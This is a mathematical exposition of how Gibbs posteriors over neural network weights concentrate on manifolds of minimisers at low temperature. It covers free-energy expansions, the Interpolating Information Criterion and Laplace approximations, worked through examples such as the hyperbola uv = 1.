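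π(θ) det(H(θ))^(−1/2),

where H(θ) is the normal Hessian at θ.

The proof has four steps.

1. Restrict to a tube. Take the set of points within a small distance r of M. Outside it the loss exceeds L* by some margin, so the probability there shrinks exponentially in β by the bound above. The contribution of the tube to Z(β) exp(βL*) shrinks only as a power of β, as the third step shows.
2. Change variables. If r is small enough, every point of the tube has a unique nearest point θ* on M, so it can be written θ = θ* + t with t perpendicular to M. The volume element is dθ = h(θ*, t) dt dS(θ*), where dS is surface measure and h corrects for the curvature of M. For a circle of radius R, with t measured outward, h = 1 + t/R, because a strip outside the circle is longer than the circle itself. On M, h equals 1.
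3. Integrate across M. For fixed θ*, the loss is L* + ½ tᵀH(θ*)t plus a remainder that is small compared with |t|². Substituting t = s/√β turns β(L − L*) into ½ sᵀH(θ*)s in the limit, while π and h tend to π(θ*) and 1. The integral over s is Gaussian, so the contribution of the slice at θ* approaches exp(−βL*) (2π/β)^(c/2) det(H(θ*))^(−1/2) times the prior density π(θ*). (In the factor 2π/β, π is the number.)
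4. Divide. The factors exp(−βL*) and (2π/β)^(c/2) are the same for every θ*, so they cancel when one divides by Z(β). What remains is π det(H)^(−1/2), normalised over M. The cancelled factors determine the value of Z itself at low temperature.

The third step uses compactness to bound the eigenvalues of H below by a positive constant. One Gaussian function then bounds all the slices, so the limit can pass inside the integral over M. Compactness also makes the total integral over M finite.

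The prior density and the curvature both appear in the limit because they act at the same order. The loss term dominates off M but is constant on M. Two points of M therefore differ only in how much prior mass lies in a thin slice around each, which is the prior density times the width of the valley there.

Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive the same limit in *Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* from the local Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality and conditions that make M bounded and connected. The proof by Hasenpflug and colleagues requires a basis for the directions perpendicular to M that varies smoothly over the whole of M. Some compact manifolds have no such basis, so Masiha and colleagues avoid this requirement by dividing M into patches that each have one.

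### The density for squared loss

For an interpolating network with squared loss and a J of full row rank, the normal Hessian has the same eigenvalues as the tangent kernel JJᵀ, so the limiting density is proportional to

π(θ) det(JJᵀ)^(−1/2).

A two-weight network with a bounded M shows the effect of the second factor. Let f(x) = u²x₁ + v²x₂, with the single example x = (1, 4) and y = 1. The minimisers form the ellipse u² + 4v² = 1, which satisfies every condition of Hwang's theorem, and JJᵀ = 4u² + 64v², which is 4 at (1, 0) and 16 at (0, ½). With a prior that is constant near the ellipse, the limiting density is twice as high at (1, 0) as at (0, ½). The band where the output is within a small δ of the label is also twice as wide at (1, 0), where its width is δ, as at (0, ½), where it is δ/2.

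In a linear model J does not depend on the weights, so the determinant is constant and cancels when the density is normalised. With a Gaussian prior of variance s² on each weight, the limit is a Gaussian on the flat set M, centred at the interpolating weights of smallest norm, with variance s² in every direction along M.

With many training examples, the determinant can vary greatly over M. For 2,000 examples and one output, if every eigenvalue of JJᵀ is 1% larger at one point of M than at another, the factor det(JJᵀ)^(−1/2) is about 21,000 times smaller at the first point. Masiha and colleagues derive a lower bound on the limiting density that behaves similarly. The bound contains the ratio of the smallest normal curvature to the largest curvature, raised to the power c/2, so it can be extremely small when the codimension is high.

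### The prior conditioned on interpolation

The density has a simpler description in terms of the network's outputs. De Bortoli and Desolneux (2021) derived the limit without a tube around M, using the coarea formula, in *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures*. The coarea formula is a change of variables for maps that lower the dimension. One integrates first over each set of weights with the same output vector z, and then over z. If G maps weights to training outputs, then for any function g,

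∫ g(θ) det(JJᵀ)^(1/2) dθ = ∫ ( ∫_{G = z} g dS ) dz.

Let φ be any bounded continuous function of the weights. Choosing g = φ π exp(−βL) det(JJᵀ)^(−1/2) gives

∫ φ exp(−βL) π dθ = ∫ exp(−β‖z − y‖²/2) A_φ(z) dz,

where A_φ(z) is the integral of φ π det(JJᵀ)^(−1/2) over the weights with output z.

When φ = 1, A₁(z) is the density of the network's output vector under the prior on the weights. The factor exp(−β‖z − y‖²/2) represents label noise in the Bayesian reading, and it narrows around z = y as β grows. If A_φ and A₁ are continuous at y and A₁(y) is positive, the mean of φ under the Gibbs distribution tends to A_φ(y)/A₁(y). This ratio is the prior mean of φ given that G(θ) = y, so the limiting distribution is the prior conditioned on interpolating the data.

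Since interpolation usually has prior probability zero, the meaning of "conditioned" depends on how one approaches the event. Here one approaches it by bringing the outputs ever closer to the labels. The equations uv = 1 and v = 1/u describe the same curve, but conditioning on |v − 1/u| ≤ δ and letting δ go to zero puts more probability on points with large |u| than doing the same with |uv − 1| ≤ δ. The loss (v − 1/u)²/2 would give this other distribution in the limit, although it has the same minimisers.

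The coarea argument also covers cases outside Hwang's theorem. De Bortoli and Desolneux treat losses ‖G(θ) − y‖^q for any positive integer q. For q above 2 the Hessian is zero on M, so the theorem does not apply, yet the limiting density is the same. The coarea formula also holds for maps with kinks. In the ReLU example f(x) = max(0, ux) + b, JJᵀ jumps where the line of minimisers bends, which lowers the density per unit length by a factor of √2. Beyond the bend, the line is also √2 times as long per unit of u, so the density as a function of u has no jump.

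### The hyperbola uv = 1

The hyperbola is not compact, so Hwang's theorem does not apply to it. With standard Gaussian priors on u and v, however, A_φ is continuous at z = 1, and the coarea argument goes through. Here det(JJᵀ)^(1/2) = √(u² + v²), and the limiting density with respect to length along the curve is proportional to

exp(−(u² + v²)/2) / √(u² + v²).

A step du along the curve v = 1/u has length √(u² + v²) du/|u|, so the square roots cancel. The density in s = log|u| is proportional to exp(−cosh 2s). It is symmetric around s = 0, where |u| = |v| = 1, and each branch has probability ½.

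The distribution is far from uniform along the curve. Per unit length, the density at (1, 1) is about 4.5 times that at (2, ½). The prior accounts for a factor of 3.1 and the width of the valley for 1.5. About 89% of the probability lies where |u| is between ½ and 2. With the prior density alone, that share would be 85%.

Replacing the Gaussian prior with a constant one on the box where |u| and |v| are at most 10 isolates the effect of the width factor. The distribution of s is then uniform between −log 10 and log 10. The part of the curve where |u| is between ½ and 2 makes up 12% of its length inside the box but has 30% of the probability in the limit. De Bortoli and Desolneux show that one has to multiply the prior by det(JJᵀ)^(1/2) to obtain a uniform distribution along M. They need this correction because the uniform distribution on a constraint set is standard in statistical physics,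 and the low-temperature limit does not in general produce it.

The formula also shows that the failure occurs at label 0. The prior density of uv at z is K₀(|z|)/π, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function and π is the usual constant. K₀(|z|) goes to infinity as z goes to 0, so A₁ is not continuous at 0, the label for which the minimisers cross.

### Isolated minimisers and pieces of different dimension

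When M consists of finitely many points, c equals d and surface measure reduces to counting measure. If every Hessian is positive definite, the limit gives minimiser θᵢ a probability proportional to π(θᵢ) det(∇²L(θᵢ))^(−1/2). If a network has isolated minimisers that differ only in the order of its hidden units, as when a student network is the same size as its teacher, a Gaussian prior with equal variances gives them equal probability.

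*Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (Litman, 2025) derives the same curvature weights for a network in which the states of the units are random, rather than the parameters. Litman also checked numerically, in one dimension, that the exact Gibbs distribution approaches these weights rather than equal ones. The effect of curvature is modest in one dimension, but in d dimensions a minimiser that is 10% more curved in every direction than another has a probability lower by a factor of 1.1^(d/2), which is about 117 for d = 100.

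If M has several separate pieces, each contributes to Z(β) a term proportional to β^(−c/2), where c is the codimension of that piece. Pieces of equal codimension receive probability in proportion to the integral of π det(H)^(−1/2) over each. If the codimensions differ, all the probability in the limit lies on the pieces of lowest codimension, so Hwang's theorem uses only the manifolds of highest dimension.

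Consider two weights at distance r from the origin and the loss ½r²(r² − 1)². The minimisers are the origin, with codimension 2, and the unit circle, with codimension 1. The origin is flatter, with curvature 1 compared with 4 across the circle. However, with a constant prior, the ratio of the probability near the origin to the probability near the circle is about √(2/(πβ)), or 0.8% at β = 10,000. Curvature affects only the constant factor in this ratio, while the difference in codimension determines the power of β. The constant still matters at finite β, because a piece of higher codimension with a much larger constant can hold most of the probability until β is very large.

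For almost all labels, every piece of an interpolating network's zero-loss set M has the same codimension nk, so the pieces can differ in dimension only for exceptional labels. For example, the ReLU network f(x) = v max(0, ux) with label 0 has two pieces of minimisers, the half-plane u ≤ 0 and the ray v = 0, u > 0. The half-plane has codimension 0 and prior probability ½. As β grows, Z(β) falls to ½ and the Gibbs distribution converges to the prior conditioned on u ≤ 0, which gives the ray probability zero. Where pieces of M cross, or where the normal Hessian is singular, dimensions alone do not determine the limit.

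### How fast the distributions converge

Hasenpflug and colleagues measure convergence in the Wasserstein distance of order p. This is the p-th root of the mean p-th power of the distance moved when one probability distribution is rearranged into another, using the rearrangement that makes this mean smallest. They prove that if the loss has 2p + 2 continuous derivatives near M and its minimisers form a finite union of compact manifolds, then the distance between the Gibbs distribution and its limit is at most a constant times β^(−1/(2p)). The rate is β^(−1/2) for p = 1 and slower for larger p.

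The exponent 1/2 is the best possible in general. If L(θ) = θ²/2 with no prior, the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian of variance 1/β, its limit is a point mass at 0, and the distance of order 2 between them is exactly 1/√β. With c normal directions, the mean squared distance from M is about the sum of the c inverse eigenvalues of the normal Hessian, divided by β. If c = 2,000, all the eigenvalues are 1 and β = 10,000, the typical distance from M is about 0.45. The constant in the rate includes this dependence on the number of examples.

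The rates are slower for large p because some of the probability is near the wrong part of M. Hasenpflug and colleagues give an example with one weight and two minimisers, at 0 and 2. The loss is x² exp(x) near 0 and (x − 2)² near 2. The second derivatives are equal, so each minimiser has probability ½ in the limit. At finite β, a higher-order expansion of the integral around 0 shows that the probability near 0 exceeds ½ by about 0.14/β. Moving this excess to the other minimiser, a distance of 2, contributes a term of order β^(−1/p) to the distance of order p. This prediction agrees with their numerical results, which decay like β^(−1/3) for p = 3 and like β^(−1/21) for p = 18.

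They recover the rate β^(−1/2) for every p under the extra condition that the mass near each point of M approaches its limit from below. This holds if there is only one minimiser, or if the loss and the prior look the same around every point of M up to a linear change of the normal coordinates. Most networks will not satisfy the condition exactly.

For losses ‖G(θ) − y‖^q, De Bortoli and Desolneux prove that the distance of order 1 is at most a constant times β^(−1/q), with or without a prior factor. The bound shrinks more slowly for larger q because the loss is flatter near its minimisers, and for a fourth-power loss it is of order β^(−1/4). They assume that ‖G(θ)‖ grows at least as a power of ‖θ‖, which makes M compact. They also note that some averages converge faster than the distribution as a whole. For squared loss, the mean loss approaches its limit as 1/β because the gradient of the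 loss is zero on M, whereas the bound for the mean of a general smooth function is only β^(−1/2).

Masiha and colleagues prove the β^(−1/2) rate for order 1 on a compact connected M, with a single constant for a whole family of losses that depend smoothly on a parameter. They use the Gibbs distribution to estimate the maximum of another function over M, by sampling from it and averaging the top fraction δ of that function's values. If M has dimension D, the error is of order δ^(1/D) + β^(−1/2)/δ, so an error of order ε requires β of order ε^(−2(D+1)), up to constants. For ε = 0.1 and D = 10 this is 10²², so the method is practical only when M has few dimensions. The β^(−1/2) convergence rate itself does not depend on D.

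### Flat minima and the choice of parameters

The factor det(H)^(−1/2) is larger where the valley is wider, which suggests that the limit favours flat minima. Litman writes that "Flatter minima carry larger weight". The usual objection is that flatness depends on the coordinates. A smooth change of parameters can make a flat minimum sharp by changing the Hessian, without changing the set of functions the network can compute.

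The hyperbola shows that both sides are partly right. On the branch where both weights are positive, use the coordinates a = log u and b = log v. The network is then f(x) = exp(a + b)x, and the minimisers form the straight line a + b = 0. The Jacobian on this line is (1, 1), so JJᵀ = 2 everywhere on it. The points (u, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) had curvatures of 2 and about 100 in the original weights, but they are equally flat in the new coordinates.

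The limiting distribution has not changed. Probability densities also transform under a change of coordinates, and the Gaussian prior on u and v becomes a density in a and b that is proportional to exp(−cosh 2a) on the line a + b = 0. Because the determinant is now constant, the limit has this density along the line, which agrees with the earlier calculation because a = s. The variation along M that came from curvature in the old coordinates comes from the prior in the new ones. In general, as Léger and Vialard (2022) explain in *A geometric Laplace method*, one can always choose coordinates in which the loss is exactly quadratic around a nondegenerate minimum, but the change of coordinates alters the volume element, and the complications reappear there.

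Curvature and prior density therefore explain the limit that holds in all coordinates only when combined. The limit puts more probability on the parts of M near which the prior gives more mass to parameters whose outputs are close to the labels. This description does not require the Hessian.

The parameterisation still matters if one chooses the prior by formula. Putting independent standard Gaussians on a and b instead of on u and v gives a different prior, and so a different model. The density on the line is then proportional to exp(−a²), and the probability that u lies between ½ and 2 falls from 89% to 67%. Using noisy gradient descent involves a similar choice, because noise of equal size in every weight corresponds to a constant reference density in those weights. "Flat" therefore has a definite meaning for a given training procedure, but that meaning comes from the procedure, not the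 loss.

A preference for some points of M over others also need not be a preference among functions. Every point of the hyperbola computes f(x) = x, so the distribution along it has no effect on predictions. It does affect predictions in other networks, such as f(x) = uvx₁ + wx₂ with standard Gaussian priors on the three weights. With the single example x = (1, 1), y = 1, M is the surface uv + w = 1. In the limit, the coefficient uv of the first input lies within 0.1 of zero with probability 24%, compared with 9% if a single standard Gaussian weight replaces the product. The difference looks like an effect of flatness in weight space, where JJᵀ = u² + v² + 1 is smallest at u = v = 0, but in function space it comes from the prior on uv, whose density peaks at zero.

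## The free-energy expansion at low temperature

In the proof of Hwang's theorem, the factors exp(−βL*) and (2π/β)^(c/2) cancel, so they do not affect the limiting distribution on M. But they determine the size of Z(β), and therefore the free energy.

### One isolated minimum

Suppose the loss has a single minimiser θ*, where the Hessian H is positive definite. Laplace's method replaces L by L* + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*) and the prior by its value at θ*. The remaining integral is Gaussian, and minus its logarithm is

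F(β) = βL* + (d/2) log β − (d/2) log 2π − log π(θ*) + ½ log det H,

with an error of order 1/β when the loss and the prior are smooth. (In log 2π, π is the number.) With several such minimisers one adds their contributions to Z(β), a rule that the *Laplace method* entry of the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives for a finite number of points.

Each weight adds ½ log β because the peak narrows as β^(−1/2) in every direction. If the loss is an average over n examples and β = n, the d weights together add (d/2) log n. This is the penalty for model size in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing statistical models.

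For one weight, Léger and Vialard quote the next term. Writing a for L″ and taking all derivatives at θ*, the relative error in Z is approximately 1/β times

π″/(2aπ) − π′L‴/(2a²π) − L⁗/(8a²) + 5(L‴)²/(24a³).

The curvature a appears in every denominator, so the approximation is worse when the minimum is flatter. For example, take two weights with standard Gaussian priors and the loss ½(θ₁² + εθ₂²), with ε = 10⁻⁶. The exact Z is ((1 + β)(1 + βε))^(−1/2), which is 0.032 at β = 1,000. Laplace's formula gives 1/(β√ε) = 1, about 32 times too much. In the formula, θ₂ varies over a width of 1/√(βε), about 32, but the prior confines it to a width of about 1. The formula becomes accurate only when β is well above a million.

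An overparameterised network that interpolates its data has ε = 0 in at least d − nk directions. The determinant is then zero, so the formula gives Z = ∞ however large β is, even though Z is at most 1.

### A manifold of minimisers

The repair is to apply Laplace's method only across M, as in the proof of Hwang's theorem. Under the conditions of that theorem, integrating the contributions of the slices over M and taking minus the logarithm gives

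F(β) = βL* + (c/2) log β − (c/2) log 2π − log ∫_M π det(H)^(−1/2) dS + o(1),

where H is now the normal Hessian and o(1) stands for an error that vanishes as β grows. When M is a point, c = d and the earlier formula returns. Otherwise the d − c directions along M contribute nothing to the coefficient of log β, because the width of the distribution in those directions does not shrink.

*Asymptotic Analysis of Gaussian Integrals, II* (Ellis and Rosen, 1981) derives such expansions for integrals over function spaces when the minimum points form a nondegenerate manifold. Léger and Vialard computed the next term for minimisers that form the graph of a map between two spaces of equal dimension. This term is of relative order 1/β and involves several kinds of curvature, including that of M itself. The bending of M therefore affects the leading constant only through its surface area.

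For an interpolating network with squared loss and a J of full row rank, c is nk, the number of outputs the network has to fit, regardless of the number of weights. With 400,000 weights, one output and 2,000 examples, raising β from 10,000 to 100,000 increases F by about 2,300, whereas the isolated-minimum formula would give about 460,000. Redundant outputs don't add to c. In the network f(x) = uvwx with examples (1, 1) and (2, 2), both examples impose the same equation, so c is 1.

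The integral in the constant term is also familiar. Since det(H) = det(JJᵀ), it is A₁(y), the density that the prior gives to the network's outputs at the observed labels, so

F(β) = (nk/2) log(β/2π) − log A₁(y) + o(1).

The generalisation bound of Maurer and colleagues contains the term 2F(β)/n. For one output per example and a loss that is quadratic near M, this term grows like log β. The loss they bound is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative once β is large enough, though it can be informative over a wide range of temperatures.

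Dividing by β gives a cruder result that needs no smoothness: F(β)/β tends to L* as β → ∞. Since L ≥ L*, we have F ≥ βL*. The variational formula gives F ≤ β(L* + ε) − log P₀(L ≤ L* + ε) for every ε > 0, and after division by β the last term tends to zero. *Large deviations for linear regressions* (2026) uses this limit to study the minimum of a regularised squared loss over random datasets, because an integral is easier to average than a minimum. There β multiplies both the squared error and the regulariser, so the limit is the minimum of their sum.

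The convergence is slow. For c = 2,000 and β = 10,000, the logarithmic term alone adds 0.92 to F/β.

### The distribution of the loss

The mean loss approaches L* faster, and the expansion determines the whole distribution of the loss, not only its mean. For any t > −1, the definition of Z gives

E_β[exp(−tβ(L − L*))] = exp(tβL*) Z(β(1 + t)) / Z(β).

By the expansion, Z(β) exp(βL*) behaves like a constant times β^(−c/2). The constant cancels in the ratio, so the right-hand side tends to (1 + t)^(−c/2), which is the corresponding average for a Gamma variable with shape c/2 and scale 1. Because these averages converge for all t in an interval around zero, β(L − L*) converges in distribution to this Gamma variable, and all its moments converge too. The limiting mean and variance are both c/2.

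The mean excess loss is therefore approximately c/(2β), which is the equipartition rule of physics: each direction in which the energy is quadratic holds an average energy of T/2. The prior and the curvature affect only the constant, so they drop out of the limit law, which is the same near every part of M. (The argument uses only the power of β. Where M has crossings and Z falls as β^(−λ) with some other learning coefficient λ, possibly with logarithmic factors, the shape of the Gamma variable is λ.)

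With squared loss, the Gamma law follows directly from the distribution of the outputs. Under the Gibbs distribution the density of the output vector z is proportional to exp(−β‖z − y‖²/2) A₁(z), so at large β the nk training errors are nearly independent Gaussians of variance 1/β. This matches the label noise assumed in the Bayesian reading, and a typical draw fits the labels no more closely than that. If the limit law already applies at c = 2,000 and β = 10,000, the loss of a draw has mean 0.1 and standard deviation about 0.003, and the probability of a loss below 0.05 is less than 10⁻⁸³. Such low losses are rare because almost none of the volume is near zero loss, even though the density is highest there.

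The Gamma law also determines how the free energy F divides into its parts. The difference F − βL* is the sum of β times the mean excess loss, which tends to c/2, and the divergence of the Gibbs distribution from the prior, which grows like (c/2) log β.

### Check 1: linear regression with more weights than examples

Let the outputs be Xθ, where the n × d matrix X has full row rank and d > n, and give each weight an independent Gaussian prior of variance s². Write K = XXᵀ. The outputs then have a Gaussian prior with covariance s²K, and Z(β) is a Gaussian integral over the n outputs. The result is exact at every β:

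F(β) = ½ log det(I + βs²K) + ½ yᵀ(s²K + I/β)⁻¹y.

As β grows, this approaches

(n/2) log β + ½ log det(s²K) + ‖θ_min‖²/(2s²),

where θ_min = XᵀK⁻¹y is the interpolating weight vector of smallest norm. The manifold formula gives the same. The prior integrates over the flat set M to (2πs²)^(−n/2) exp(−‖θ_min‖²/(2s²)), the determinant is the constant det K, and the factors of 2π cancel. The error is approximately

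(tr((s²K)⁻¹) − ‖(s²K)⁻¹y‖²) / (2β).

Its first part sums the inverse eigenvalues of s²K, so small eigenvalues and large n both delay the expansion.

The Gibbs distribution over weights is also Gaussian. Its mean is s²Xᵀ(s²K + I/β)⁻¹y, which tends to the minimum-norm solution θ_min as β → ∞. The variance is s²/(1 + βs²κ) in a row-space direction with eigenvalue κ of K, and it remains s² at every temperature in the d − n directions that X maps to zero. The limit is the Gaussian on the solution plane described earlier, centred at θ_min. Although θ_min is the mean of this limit, a typical draw is far from it, at a distance of about 631s when d = 400,000 and n = 2,000.

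### Check 2: the hyperbola uv = 1

For the two-weight network with label 1 and standard Gaussian priors, the prior density of the output at 1 is K₀(1)/π ≈ 0.134, where K₀ is the Bessel function introduced earlier. With c = 1, the expansion gives Z(β) ≈ 0.134 √(2π/β) ≈ 0.336/√β. M is unbounded here, but the expansion still holds because the output density is smooth near 1.

The correction follows from Léger and Vialard's one-dimensional formula, with the output z in place of the weight. The loss ½(z − 1)² is quadratic in z, so only the first term of the formula remains. That term equals K₀″(1)/(2K₀(1)), or about 1.21, so the relative correction to Z is about 1.21/β.

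Numerical integration of the exact formula for Z gives 0.1224 at β = 10 and 0.03401 at β = 100, while the leading term gives 0.1062 and 0.03359. The exact values are 15% and 1.23% higher, compared with predicted differences of 12% and 1.21%. The next table adds a linear model with two weights, x = (0.6, 0.8), y = 2 and s = 1.

| Model | β | Exact F | Expansion of F | β × mean loss (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
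| Linear | 10 | 3.017 | 3.151 | 0.620 |
| Linear | 100 | 4.288 | 4.303 | 0.515 |
| uv = 1 | 10 | 2.100 | 2.242 | 0.667 |
| uv = 1 | 100 | 3.381 | 3.393 | 0.512 |

The Gamma law also explains the earlier threshold of about 330. A Gamma(½) variable is half the square of a standard Gaussian, so it exceeds 3.32 with probability 1%. For the loss to be below 0.01 with probability 99%, β must therefore be about 3.32/0.01 = 332.

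### The dual model over outputs

Both checks replaced an integral over weights by an integral over outputs. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023) generalized this replacement, which they call Bayesian duality, in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*. The original model has d weights, a prior π and a likelihood. The dual model's unknowns are the nk outputs z, with prior density A₁(z) and the same likelihood of y given z. By the coarea formula, both models assign the same evidence to the labels at every temperature. This requires only d > nk and some integrability. The dual loss ½‖z − y‖² has one isolated minimum, with the identity as its Hessian, so the manifold expansion for an interpolating network is the classical expansion of the dual model.

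The classical expansion also needs A₁ to be smooth at y. Hodgkinson and colleagues prove that A₁ is smooth everywhere if J has full row rank at all weights and the sets G = z satisfy one of two topological conditions. Linear models meet these requirements, but the network uv does not, because its Jacobian vanishes at the origin. Its A₁ goes to infinity at z = 0 but is smooth around z = 1, so the requirements are not necessary for smoothness at a particular y.

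In the first section, the negative log evidence was F(β) + (nk/2) log(2π/β). At low temperature the log β terms cancel, so the evidence of an interpolating model tends to a finite limit A₁(y), the density its prior assigned to the labels. The evidence can therefore rank models that all fit the data perfectly.

### The Interpolating Information Criterion

A₁(y) is an integral over a surface that may have hundreds of thousands of dimensions. To approximate it, Hodgkinson and colleagues use Laplace's method a second time, now along M. They replace the prior by π_τ, proportional to π^(1/τ), and let τ go to zero after β has gone to infinity. For a Gaussian prior, this means shrinking the variance. Write R = −log π, N = nk, θ₀ for the weights where the prior is highest, and θ* for the weights on M where the prior is highest. Then minus the log evidence is approximately

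(R(θ*) − R(θ₀))/τ + ½ log det J(θ*)J(θ*)ᵀ + (N/2) log(2πτ) + ½ log 𝒦.

The factor 𝒦 is the determinant of the Hessian of R along M at θ*, divided by the determinant of the Hessian of R over all weights at θ₀. It compares how sharply the prior peaks at θ* within M with how sharply it peaks at θ₀.

The order of the limits matters. If β rises and τ falls at similar rates, the evidence concentrates at the minimiser of a weighted sum of loss and R, as a cold posterior does. Taking β to infinity first forces exact interpolation, and taking τ to zero then selects the interpolating weights with the highest prior density.

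The best τ is 2(R(θ*) − R(θ₀))/N. Substituting it, multiplying by 2/N and dropping constants gives the criterion:

IIC = log(R(θ*) − R(θ₀)) + (1/N) log det JJᵀ + (1/N) log 𝒦 − log N.

Lower values of the criterion are better. The first term is small if the data can be fitted close to the prior's peak, and the second is small if the loss at θ* is flat in the directions normal to M. The third measures how quickly the prior falls off along M. For linear regression with a Gaussian prior, 𝒦 = 1 and the criterion is 2 log‖θ_min‖ + (1/n) log det K − log n. This is exact because the limiting evidence is Gaussian and the best prior variance is ‖θ_min‖²/n.

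The hyperbola tests the approximation in a case where the second Laplace step is not exact. With priors of variance τ, the true density of the output at 1 is K₀(1/τ)/(πτ). At θ* = (1, 1), R(θ*) − R(θ₀) = 1, det JJᵀ = 2 and 𝒦 = 2, so the approximate density is ½ exp(−1/τ)/√(2πτ). That is half the correct value as τ → 0, because the formula omits (−1, −1), which has the same prior density. Counting both points corrects this factor of 2, but the approximation is still about 10% too high at τ = 1 and 16% too high at the recommended τ = 2.

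The missing factor matters more in larger networks. Hodgkinson and colleagues assume that θ* is unique, but under a Gaussian prior with equal variances, a network with h interchangeable hidden units typically has at least h! equally good copies of θ*. With 100 hidden units and N = 2,000, counting the copies lowers the criterion by about 0.36. This doesn't affect comparisons between networks of equal width, but it does when the widths differ.

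The reported evidence is encouraging but narrow. Hodgkinson and colleagues fitted random Fourier features, a linear model on randomly chosen nonlinear functions of the input, to subsamples of 1,000 MNIST examples and averaged over 100 repetitions. They computed BIC where there were fewer features than examples and the new criterion where there were more. If the region where the numbers of features and examples are close is left out, the combined curve shows double descent, falling again as the number of features grows past the number of examples, as the mean squared error does. Because the model is linear in its weights, the experiment does not test the approximation along a curved M.

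They explain the second descent with the dual model. If each weight has prior variance 1/d, the dual prior concentrates as d grows, just as a likelihood does as n grows, so weights and examples exchange roles. With suitable priors, the evidence might therefore increase with network size.

Even if the approximation is good, the derivation covers only losses whose minimisers fit the labels exactly. This excludes cross-entropy classification, for which Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest using a squared-error loss instead. High evidence also does not guarantee low test error. The follow-up *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (2023) acknowledges several objections researchers have raised to the evidence as a measure of model quality, and uses the same techniques to build a PAC-Bayes bound for overparameterised models.

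### Adding the prior precision to the Hessian

Practitioners usually avoid integrals over M altogether. They train the network to a point θ̂ that maximises exp(−βL)π and fit one Gaussian there. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, describe the current recipe for Gaussian noise and independent Gaussian priors. In the present notation, with equal prior variances, the Gaussian has mean θ̂ and inverse covariance

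Ω = βJᵀJ + I/s².

Adding the prior precision I/s² makes the singular matrix JᵀJ invertible. The determinant of Ω is s^(−2d) det(I + βs²JJᵀ), so the corresponding estimate of F contains (nk/2) log β, with the correct coefficient. For a linear model, the log density is exactly quadratic, so the Gaussian is the Gibbs distribution itself and the estimate of F equals the exact formula above.

On the hyperbola, the recipe's error persists at low temperature because the Gaussian spreads along the tangent line while the minimisers curve away from it. As β grows, θ̂ tends to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). At (1, 1), the variance across the curve vanishes and the variance along the tangent line u + v = 2 tends to 1. A draw is then (1 + r, 1 − r), where r is Gaussian with variance ½. Its output is 1 − r², so the average output is ½ although the label is 1, and the average loss is 0.375. The true mean loss is about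 0.005 at β = 100 and continues to fall as β grows.

Part of the error comes from using JᵀJ for the Hessian, which omits the residual times the second derivative of the output. The residual uv − 1 is not quite zero at θ̂ because the prior pulls the weights inward. Here β(uv − 1) is exactly −1, so after multiplication by β the omitted term is as large as the prior precision. Including it halves the variance along the tangent and lowers the average loss to 0.094, but the average loss still does not go to zero.

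The estimate of Z is less affected. Using JᵀJ and adding the two mirror-image Gaussians gives 0.520/√β, 55% above the true 0.336/√β. Using the full Hessian instead gives 0.368/√β, which is 10% too high and agrees with the second Laplace step of the IIC. The error in F is therefore a constant, though it could be large in a network with many curved directions.

One remedy is to keep the Gaussian but change how predictions are made. The linearised Laplace approximation does this by replacing the network with its first-order expansion around θ̂. Raha and colleagues trace the method to a 2019 proposal for correcting severe underfitting. At (1, 1) the expansion outputs u + v − 1, which equals 1 for every draw on the tangent line. The expansion has the same outputs and Jacobian at θ̂ as the network, so θ̂ also maximises the posterior density of the linear model. The Gaussian is therefore that model's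 exact posterior under the original prior. For a new input with gradient g, the noise-free output has variance gᵀΩ⁻¹g. At low temperature this variance tends to s² times the squared length of the component of g orthogonal to the span of the training gradients.

Those predictions may differ from the original network's. Raha and colleagues cite results showing that Laplace approximations are asymptotically exact for infinitely wide networks. For other networks, they say, the classical theory does not directly apply because of flat directions and multiple modes, and the Gaussian is a local description around one solution.

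Ω is a d × d matrix, so to save computation some methods keep only the rows and columns for a chosen subset of weights, which in effect freezes the others and adds a further error. Raha and colleagues proved that every such method underestimates an idealised version of the full approximation's predictive variance, and that the gap never widens as the subset grows.

Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025), in *Walking on the Fiber*, replace the single Gaussian with samples. They start many copies of the trained network at θ̂ and repeatedly move each one in its own random direction, running a few steps of gradient descent after each move to bring the loss back down. The copies spread along the curved low-loss set. In their regression example, even a Gaussian fitted to these samples misrepresented the set, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed code for its inputs, to straighten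 the paths. They report better-calibrated uncertainty than with Gaussian approximations.

The procedure stays near M but does not weight the points of M by π det(H)^(−1/2). It chooses paths uniformly and then chooses points uniformly along each path in the learned code, so its samples need not follow the low-temperature Gibbs distribution.

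## Minimum sets with crossings and degenerate directions

With label 0, the two-weight network f(x) = uvx has the loss u²v²/2, which is minimised on the two axes of the (u, v) plane. Away from the origin, each axis is a regular minimum set of codimension 1. The curvature across the horizontal axis at (u, 0) is u², so with standard Gaussian priors the density from Hwang's theorem would be proportional to exp(−u²/2)/|u|. The integral of this function diverges at the origin, so it cannot be normalised to a probability density. The constant term of the free-energy expansion contains the same integral, so it is minus infinity.

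At finite temperature the divergence is cut off. At (u, 0), the distribution extends about 1/(√β|u|) across the axis. Laplace's method ignores the other axis, which is reasonable only if this width is smaller than |u|, so |u| must exceed about β^(−1/4). The integral of 1/u from β^(−1/4) to 1 is ¼ log β. Adding the contributions of the four half-axes gives Z(β) ≈ log β / √(2πβ).

For this network the integral also has a closed form:

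Z(β) = exp(1/(4β)) K₀(1/(4β)) / √(2πβ),

where K₀ is the Bessel function that gave the prior density of uv. Since K₀(x) is close to log(2/x) − 0.577 for small x,

Z(β) ≈ 0.80 (½ log β + 0.75) / √β.

At β = 100, the exact value is 0.2443 and this approximation gives 0.2436. The log β term alone gives 0.184, so the constant 0.75 matters at any practical temperature.

### How slowly the probability gathers at the crossing

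Let r be the larger of |u| and |v|, which measures the distance from the crossing. For a small fixed δ and β well above δ^(−4), the probability that r exceeds δ is approximately

4 (log(1/δ) + 0.06) / (log β + 1.50).

This tends to zero for every δ, so the Gibbs distributions converge to a point mass at the origin, but very slowly. At β = 10⁶, 62% of the probability still lies farther than 0.1 from the origin. The share is 32% at β = 10¹² and falls to 10% only when β reaches about 10⁴⁰.

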